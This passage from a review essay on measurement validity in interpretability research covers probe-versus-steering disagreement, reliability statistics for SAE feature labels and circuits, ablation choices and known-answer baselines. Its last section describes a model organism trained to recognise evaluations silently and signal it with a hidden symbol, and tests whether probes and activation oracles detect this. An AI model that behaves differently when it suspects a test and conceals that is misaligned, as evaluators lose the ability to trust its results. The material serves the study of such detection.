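Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ fully accounts for the noise and favours detection. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

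For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes scored .96 to .98 on detection, compared with .60 to .89 for the difference in means. The best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means for truthfulness, but about equally strongly for sentiment.

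Yap built the steering vectors from probe weights and did not test differences in means. This matters for the result Yap considers most informative, a comparison of tool use and risk calibration. Both probes used the same SAE at the same layer and were almost equally accurate (R² of .792 and .795). The tool-use vector increased the number of actions but the risk vector did not, so Yap concluded that the network represents risk without using it to choose its behaviour. However, a difference-in-means vector for risk might have changed behaviour where the probe vector failed to. Yap also judged the risk vector by the number of tool calls. On the risk trait's own score, the share of calls that run code or write files, the vector had an effect of 0.40 in the expected direction.

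### Information that is present but unused

Probing and steering may also disagree for a more basic reason. Both methods can be right if a probe finds information that the network's later layers never use, because steering along the probe's direction will then have no effect.

The invented entities may be such a case. Gemma 2 2B often makes up an answer about Norlandia, although its activations separate real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference in means between invented and real entities to the activations, the model refused less often. When they removed a direction that detects invented entities, the model's next-word prediction was essentially unchanged. This suggests that the model does not use that direction, but it may use another, because they had already found two nearly orthogonal directions that carry the same information.

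Shafran and Geva offer a way to locate the failure. For a small push, they show that the change in the probability of words expressing a concept is approximately a product:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to movement along the direction. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the probability of the concept's words to change, and it is near zero when they are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is how far the reaction favours those words over others. Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while poor alignment could reverse it. A steering failure can therefore come from the test prompts rather than the direction.

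They also trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and detected concepts only 3% less accurately. Much of the disagreement between reading and steering was therefore avoidable for these concepts, because the networks could use the information but the ordinary probes had picked directions with little influence.

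Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts and found that steering could raise the probability of the intended continent by .77 in Llama 8B, while concepts related to odd and even numbers typically moved by less than .01. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered several models along probe directions for several concepts. Another model then judged which of two oppositely steered responses was closer to the intended one, with a median accuracy of .82. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations could be used to predict whether an answer would be right, but seven ways of choosing a steering direction produced no consistent improvement in correctness. This is not surprising, because a network could represent its chance of success without having any direction that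 supplies the missing knowledge.

A matrix should therefore treat the presence of information and its use as two traits, each measured by at least two methods. A probe and a difference in means, built from different texts, could measure presence, while steering and ablating the direction could measure use. If the methods agree within each trait but presence and use do not correlate, the network probably holds information that it does not use. If steering changes the behaviour but ablation does not, the direction may be able to cause the behaviour without normally doing so. This problem is especially likely when steering is strong. Yap's tool-use vector at triple strength was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations.

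*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses part of such a design. It removes the direction for one moral foundation at a time and reports that this harms the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others. The paper calls the test preliminary because it has no comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because a random direction can have a similar effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering three models towards "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and unsure. A random direction with the same side effect added 1 to 9 points, and at greater strength it too affected unsure answers far more than confident ones. A random vector could also produce some of the shift from asking to acting that Yap found under all five vectors, but Yap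 reports no such comparison.

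## Studies that repeat the same measurement under different settings

When two methods disagree about a feature or a circuit, they may be measuring different things, or one may be too noisy to match the results of any other method. A researcher has to repeat each measurement and estimate its reliability to tell which. The other cells of a multitrait-multimethod matrix are hard to interpret without these reliabilities.

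### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose that every score is the sum of a stable part and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. If the errors of two methods are unrelated, they increase the variance of each set of scores but add nothing to what the two sets have in common. The correlation therefore shrinks, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

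observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability)

If two methods measure exactly the same trait and each has a reliability of .5, their expected correlation is 1 × √(.5 × .5) = .5. An observed correlation of .4, which looks like weak agreement, would imply a true correlation of .8.

Unequal reliabilities can also reverse the comparisons within a matrix. If one method has a reliability of .9, another has a reliability of .3, and their true correlation on the same task is .8, their scores will correlate at about .42. Scores on two different tasks with a true correlation of .5 under the first method will correlate at .45. The second correlation is higher only because of noise, but Campbell and Fiske's third criterion still fails.

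Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula estimates the true correlation. As a rough illustration, if overlaps behaved like correlations and both methods were equally reliable, this correction would raise the overlap that Feldhus and colleagues found between PEAP and LRPEAP circuits from .28 to .80 for CoLA, but only from .43 to .56 for STS-B. The correction exaggerates the agreement when the two methods' errors are related, for example because both use the same unrepresentative prompts.

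### Splitting the variance by source

A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For SAE features that a researcher scores several times, it is:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between repeats. An ICC near 1 means that almost all the differences between scores are stable differences between features. By one common convention, values below .5 are poor and values above .75 are good. Some versions of the ICC also count a uniform shift as error, so they fall if a second run raises every score by .3, even though the two runs correlate perfectly.

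Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the error further. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains it for language models that rate the responses of language learners. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement (the responses) and the conditions that count as interchangeable (prompts and rating models). Each of these gets its own variance component, and so does each combination of them. Some prompts make the ratings harsher for every response, while others change which responses come out best. Relative error includes only the components that change the ranking, and absolute error adds the general shifts. The generalizability coefficient is for scores that a researcher will rank or correlate:

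coefficient = object variance ÷ (object variance + relative error variance)

The tutorial warns against estimating reliability only by rerunning the same prompt and model. The biases of that prompt and model recur in every run, so agreement between runs doesn't show whether other prompts or models would give the same result. Finding the same circuit with a different random seed is an equally narrow test if the prompts, type of ablation and cut-off stay the same.

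### Scores for automatically labelled features

The most detailed reliability study of SAE features is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They examined the usual pipeline, in which one language model (the explainer) describes a feature and another (the scorer) tests the description. They used features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring metrics:

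- *Simulation:* the scorer predicts how active the feature will be, and the score is the correlation with its actual activity.
- *Detection:* the scorer uses the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.
- *Fuzzing:* the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description.
- *Purity:* the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the feature is most active on the texts that do.

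They then varied one choice at a time, using four text corpora, five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that most activated a feature, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each description. The table gives the ICC for each choice, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | .03 / .16 | .15 / .41 | .08 / .02 | .12 / .11 |
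| Draw | −.02 / −.05 | .18 / .07 | .35 / .16 | −.01 / −.08 |
| Explainer | .57 / .44 | .75 / .85 | .30 / .13 | .48 / .29 |
| Paraphrase | .86 / .93 | .82 / .93 | .24 / .27 | .65 / .85 |

Simulation scores hardly depended on the wording of the description but changed almost completely with the draw. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation scores ranged from −.18 to .73. Its detection score was .65 every time. The instability must therefore come mainly from the scoring rather than the descriptions. The values for paraphrases are high partly because every paraphrase was scored on the same texts and Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases.

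The five draws also differed in a way that random sampling cannot easily explain. The average simulation score over all features ranged from −.12 to .52 in Pythia and from −.13 to .46 in Apertus, and the draws ranked in the same order in both models. Averages over more than 150 features should barely differ between draws if the texts for each feature are chosen independently. Something probably affected every feature at once. For example, each draw may have used texts with the same activity ranks for every feature.

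The ICC for draws counts this general shift as error, so it can fall below zero. The published means and standard deviations imply that without the shift, the reliability of simulation would still be very low, at about .12 in Pythia and .04 in Apertus. Averaging n independent repeats raises a reliability of R to nR ÷ (1 + (n − 1)R), so a researcher would need to average about 17 draws to raise reliability from .12 to .7. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

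Detection and fuzzing had low ICCs for a different reason. Features scored nearly the same on each metric, so even small errors could make the rankings unreliable. Detection uses about ten texts of each kind, so its scores move in steps of .05. The standard deviation across features within a draw was also about .05, which means most features differed by about one text. Average fuzzing scores were between .51 and .57, where .50 is chance.

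Van der Ben and colleagues mainly conclude that the choices in the pipeline matter more than the SAE. They compared three SAE architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a standard version) and estimated how much variance came from each source. According to their main text, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores for Pythia, and architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection in Apertus. Their full table gives 50% and 15% for the same two quantities. In both versions, the four pipeline choices together account for more variance than architecture on every metric.

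These percentages add up to about 100% without any share for stable differences between features, so they describe only the sources that the study varied. They also depend on how different the options were. Replacing web text with computer code is a large change, and a set of less similar SAEs might have given architecture a larger share. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which splits the variance in language models' preferences in a similar way, argues that such a share means nothing until the same calculation has been tried on data with no instrument effect. Van der Ben and colleagues report no such check. They also describe the differences between architectures in Apertus as small, but BatchTopK's published mean on detection is about 0.7 standard deviations above those of the other two.

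A difference between corpora may be a real property of the feature rather than an error. This could be true of one Pythia feature that responded to bacterial infections in general web text and to computer viruses in code. This explanation is less likely when the corpora are similar. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 no more than expected by chance, although both corpora consist largely of general web text.

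In matrix terms, this study has one trait, how interpretable a feature is, and many methods of measuring it, so it can expose method variance but cannot test discriminant validity. Measuring a second trait, such as how often a feature is active, would show whether the metrics measure interpretability or merely favour common features. Correlating simulation with detection across features could also provide same-trait, different-method values from the existing data, but van der Ben and colleagues do not report these correlations. Given the reliabilities for draws, the correlations would probably be low even if both metrics measured interpretability well on average.

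### Circuits as statistical estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applies similar reasoning to circuits. It treats a circuit as an estimate made from a sample of prompts. To produce that estimate, a researcher measures the effect of each connection on individual prompts, averages the effects over a dataset, and selects connections by some rule. Each of these stages can make the result less stable.

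Patching connections in GPT-2 Small gives their exact effects. On indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. Attribution patching approximates these effects, and with it the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise.

A connection may really matter more on some prompts than on others, so variation between prompts is not necessarily error. Averaging over prompts also removes much of this variation from the estimate. If the standard deviation across 1,000 independent prompts equals the mean, the standard error is only about 3% of the mean. Noise of that size would mostly affect connections close to the cut-off.

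To study the second stage, Méloux and colleagues changed the dataset in three ways and used EAP-IG to find a new circuit each time. They bootstrapped the original prompts 100 times, each time drawing a dataset of the original size with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets for the same task and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits.

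| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
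| Subject-verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement come from a circuit with a single connection. Without that task, which has no paraphrases, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are sensitive to the particular sample of prompts but more robust to changes in wording. However, bootstrapped and newly generated datasets of the same size should vary by about the same amount, so the large gap between their results suggests that the experiments differed in some other way. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Instability in circuits that reproduce the network so poorly is weak evidence about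 the reliability of good ones. The GPT-2 Small circuits for IOI, with errors of 11% and 3%, are better evidence, and for these the overlap of EAP-IG with itself was 0.67 to 0.88.

Even the lowest bootstrap value, 0.33, is higher than the 0.23 that Li and Subramani found between two attribution methods. The comparison is loose because they studied other models and whole components, but it suggests that sampling noise alone does not explain why the methods disagreed.

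For the third stage, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations of the attribution method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit from one configuration had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical IOI circuit. Both circuits are small, with 9 and 6 connections, and they share one of 14 distinct connections. On the greater-than task, six of the seven configurations produced circuits with almost the same error (19% or 20%), but overlaps with the most typical circuit were as low as 0.09.

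Varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so the selection was far from random. But fewer than ten connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. More prompts can reduce instability but cannot remove non-identifiability, and their experiments do not establish how much of the variation comes from each. They recommend reporting stability over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their own bootstrap results, only the circuit with one connection reaches that minimum.

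Later work suggests that some of the instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found that CEAP gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG with similar faithfulness. It also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it analysed each template separately. When a dataset mixes templates, some of the apparent noise may come from averaging over several real mechanisms.

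*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability for circuits in an image classifier. Its method tests each component on many randomly reduced versions of the data, keeps only the components selected often enough, and leaves borderline cases undecided. Across 40 random seeds, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973. But changing the seed changes only which reduced versions are used, so this is the narrow kind of reliability that the generalizability tutorial warns about. It doesn't show that another attribution method or type of ablation would find the same circuit.

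### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The settings of an ablation experiment were an early source of concern. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% for the IOI circuit with mean ablation at particular positions in the sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind such a figure:

- the size of the units that make up the circuit
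- whether to ablate units, the connections between them or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activity
- which positions in the text to ablate
- whether to destroy information or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by ablating connections instead of heads, its typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did. This was worrying because that version of the test best matches the original description of the circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

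The order of the calculation also affected the scores. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can become this large when the full network gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the divisor is then close to zero.

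Miller and colleagues argued that no single ablation is correct, because the choice partly defines the task. They illustrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three circuit-finding methods had failed to fully recover the circuit originally treated as correct, but all three succeeded once the correct circuit was defined by the same kind of ablation that they used.

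Changing the type of ablation can change which trait is measured. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, zero ablation tests for everything the network needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Mean ablation preserves information common to all the prompts, so it tests only how the network chooses between the names. Some disagreement between the two therefore doesn't mean that either result is wrong.

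Comparing ablations also requires a direct test of the difference between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a significant result on subject-verb agreement with resample ablation but not with zero or mean ablation. When it compared the ablations directly, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, which left little effect to detect.

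*Explanation Multiplicity* extends the work of Miller and colleagues, again for IOI in GPT-2 Small, by varying seven choices together, including the attribution method, the ablation, the source of the replacement activity, the metric, the cut-off and the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.04 or less.

Size explains some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-connection circuit can overlap with a 10,000-connection circuit by at most 0.001, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. To allow for size, the study also compared circuits with the same number of connections by whether most of each circuit lay in the early, middle or late layers. Two circuits still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

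In the study's analysis of variance, the main source of unreliability depended on what the researcher reports. For the size of the circuit, 79% of the variance came from the combination of ablation and replacement activity, and less than 1% from the metric. For a short statement of the circuit's location and size, the metric mattered most. Holding the metric constant reduced the chance that two analyses would disagree from 73% to 59%, while holding the random sample of prompts constant made almost no difference. A research group that standardised only the ablation, because of its effect on size, would therefore do little to make such statements agree.

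One way to deal with the remaining variation is to keep the connections that recur across settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) finds a circuit under each of many settings, counts how often each connection appears, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits under five input conditions and kept the connections that appeared in at least three. The resulting cores had between 28 and 367 connections and almost exactly matched the full circuits' accuracy, which suggests that much of the instability was in connections that had little effect on accuracy.

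*Explanation Multiplicity* used the same measures of function, but its result was less reassuring. Pairs of its circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance (kappa = .015). It mainly varied the settings of the analysis, whereas the other study varied the inputs, so a core that is stable across prompts may still depend on the ablation or metric used to find it.

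## Tests in which the right answer is known

Two methods can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the true circuit for a task consists of 20 of a network's 144 attention heads, and each of two methods selects 20 heads, 15 of them correctly. If the methods' mistakes are unrelated, their selections will share about 11 heads, for a Jaccard index of about .40. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the index will be 1. The methods are equally accurate in both cases, but they would look far better in a multitrait-multimethod matrix in the second case.

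Subtracting the baseline removes a bias that affects every task, but not one that is specific to a single trait. For example, two probes for parts of speech might both ignore grammar and simply recall the usual tag for each word. If b is the share of the variance that comes from such a bias, and the biases for different traits are unrelated, the simple model becomes:

- Same trait, different methods: t + b
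- Different traits, different methods: r × t

The matrix doesn't separate t from b, so a researcher would attribute all of t + b to the trait. To separate them, the researcher can use a test with a known answer, either applying the methods where there is no learned mechanism to find, or building a network around a known mechanism and checking whether the methods find it.

### Control tasks for probes

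Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe reads a property from a network's activations or learns the task itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

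selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned most of the random tags, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", this probe often mistagged "Systems" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them, in which case the error came from the probe and not from ELMo.

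Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

A control task rules out only the shortcut that it imitates, so high selectivity is slightly weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than Barez and colleagues suggest. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

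*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The activations also contribute, because the probe gets each word's identity from them.

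Later control tasks target other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke every other link. The paper scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a success above a failure, so .5 is chance. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of .284 in Llama 3.1 8B and .263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

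### Alignment maps on untrained networks

Probes only observe a network, so intervening might seem a safer way to find out what it computes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interventions can be just as misleading. They studied causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Their algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers B in the first case and A in the second. To test whether a network uses such a variable, a researcher proceeds as follows:

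1. Choose an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, and designate some of those numbers as the variable.
2. Run the network on two prompts, and replace the designated numbers from the first prompt with those from the second.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

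Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The researcher trains the map to produce matches and then measures this accuracy on new cases.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
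- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The neurons can be grouped so that the network computes the groups in the order the algorithm requires.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, including some that fail the fifth condition because they cannot do the task. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, flexible maps reached perfect accuracy on IOI even when the weights were random. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but its most flexible map was nearly perfect from step 0 onward.

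Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore avoids the false positives, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may not be true of some concepts. The choice of map also affects where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs have the same relation, equal or unequal, the relevant variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but flexible maps found them in every layer.

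Even flexible maps did not fit every algorithm in practice. For an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the layer seems to contain the copied input.

These results clearly illustrate a bias specific to one trait. Each map is trained on the outputs of the algorithm it is supposed to detect. Two flexible maps, trained separately for the same algorithm, could both score almost perfectly on a network that does not implement it, and their agreement would look like convergent validity.

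### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised versions of each. One version used the model's weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent each token. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the input carried no consistent information.

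For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test based on marked tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well in many settings.

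The features in the trained and randomised models were different. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate even for a feature in a randomised model, so a high score for the label does not show that training produced the feature.

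Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield features that are easy to label. Language is already sparse, because most words and concepts appear in few texts, and a random network may preserve this structure. The network may also add sparsity. In their small-scale experiments, passing word vectors through a random network made the vectors easier to describe with a few active features. They found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in transformers.

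Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by how easily their features could be labelled. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are. They also found lower label scores for the randomised versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Differences in model size and subject may therefore explain part of the conflict between the studies. Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, and they do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

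### What an untrained baseline leaves out

A score on an untrained network gives a direct estimate of how much of the usual score requires no learned mechanism:

learned part ≈ score on the trained network − score on the untrained network

In Hewitt and Liang's results, training ELMo's recurrent layers improved probe accuracy much more on one task than on another. They tested a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but random recurrent layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% on this version and 97.2% on the first layer of the trained model, a difference of 0.9 points. A comparable probe for which word depends on which in a sentence reached 79.9% on the random version and 89.7% on the trained one, a difference of 9.8 points.

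In the simple model, the baseline combines method variance with whatever the data and the architecture contribute, because an untrained network still passes on information about its input. A researcher can separate these to some extent by also scrambling the input, as Heap and colleagues did in their control.

Subtraction also assumes that the method behaves the same way on both networks. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps fitted the untrained 31-million- and 70-million-weight models better than the fully trained ones. These models never learn IOI, even when fully trained. Subtracting the untrained score would give a negative estimate of what the trained models had learned. They suspect that late training pushed the activations of these small models into a few directions, making the information in them harder to use.

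Similar scores can also have different causes. The linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the random version. On random tags, its accuracy was 65.2% on the trained layer and 75.7% on the random version. Individual words were harder to recognise in the trained layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information that ELMo had learned. Someone who compared only the part-of-speech accuracies would conclude that this layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

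A researcher could also fill the multitrait-multimethod matrix twice, once for a trained network and once for an untrained copy with random weights. Any agreement between methods about IOI in the untrained copy, beyond their agreement across different tasks, would estimate the shared bias b, which the ordinary matrix doesn't show. This would still not reveal whether the methods find the right mechanism in the trained network, or how much of it they miss.

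### Networks with a built-in circuit

To measure what a method misses, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. Most are based on networks compiled with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiled networks have known circuits, but unlike ordinary networks, most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore used each compiled network as a template and trained a more natural network to work the same way.

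They first assigned each part of the template's circuit to a component of the new network. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

- *Behaviour:* the new network gives the wrong answer.
- *Alignment:* when the experimenter transplants activity from another input into matching components of both networks, their outputs differ.
- *Strictness:* transplanting activity into a component outside the circuit changes the new network's answer.

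The strictness penalty was the main innovation. Without it, a network could pass the other two tests while components outside the intended circuit did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that this happened in networks they trained without the penalty.

Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every alignment and strictness test on held-out data. Components outside the circuit then had little effect under resample or mean ablation, but some had an effect under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. As with the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, the right answer depends partly on the type of ablation used to define it.

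Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. ACDC did best overall, but the difference between it and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network, did worse, especially when the mask covered whole components instead of connections, and plain EAP performed poorly.

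An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks components (p ≈ 0.0004). The earlier comparison may have missed this difference because the hand-found circuits were incomplete or wrong, since a method that disagrees with such a circuit could be correct.

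The weaker methods may also have shared a problem, since EAP and subnetwork probing both rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small. If small gradients make both methods overlook the same connections, they could agree and both be wrong. ACDC does not use gradients, so comparing their results with its results would help expose this error. EAP-IG does use gradients, but it samples several points, so it may find a useful gradient where EAP finds almost none.

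The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since the small gradients may result from training the networks until they passed every test. ACDC agreed little with two gradient-based methods in the study by Feldhus and colleagues, but the result for ACDC and EAP-IG here shows that such different methods can do about equally well when a network has a single clear circuit. Their disagreement in larger models may mean that those models have no such circuit, or that at least one of the methods stops working there.

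### A planted property in a large model

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, planted a known property in a much larger network to test whether interpretability tools can detect when a language model recognises a prompt as a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. The symbol then served as the correct label for each prompt.

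They tried three families of methods, all built on the original model so that none could use the meaning of the symbol:

- *Ten linear probes.* Four came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from passages in which the original model did or did not mention being tested.
- *The Jacobian Lens.* This uses a linear approximation of the later layers to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The best version compared words about evaluation with words about ordinary use.
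- *Activation Oracles.* An oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, in this case whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

The table gives the AUC for predicting the symbol just before the model starts to reason. WildChat contains real conversations with users and BBH contains reasoning problems. The prompts in EvalAwareBench and Triggers include various hints that the model is being tested.

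| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from 16 prompt pairs | .477 | .931 | .494 | .443 | .485 |
| Best probe | .794 | .850 | .512 | .527 | .661 |
| Jacobian Lens | .821 | .777 | .657 | .516 | .717 |
| Activation Oracle | .562 | .716 | .702 | .517 | .632 |

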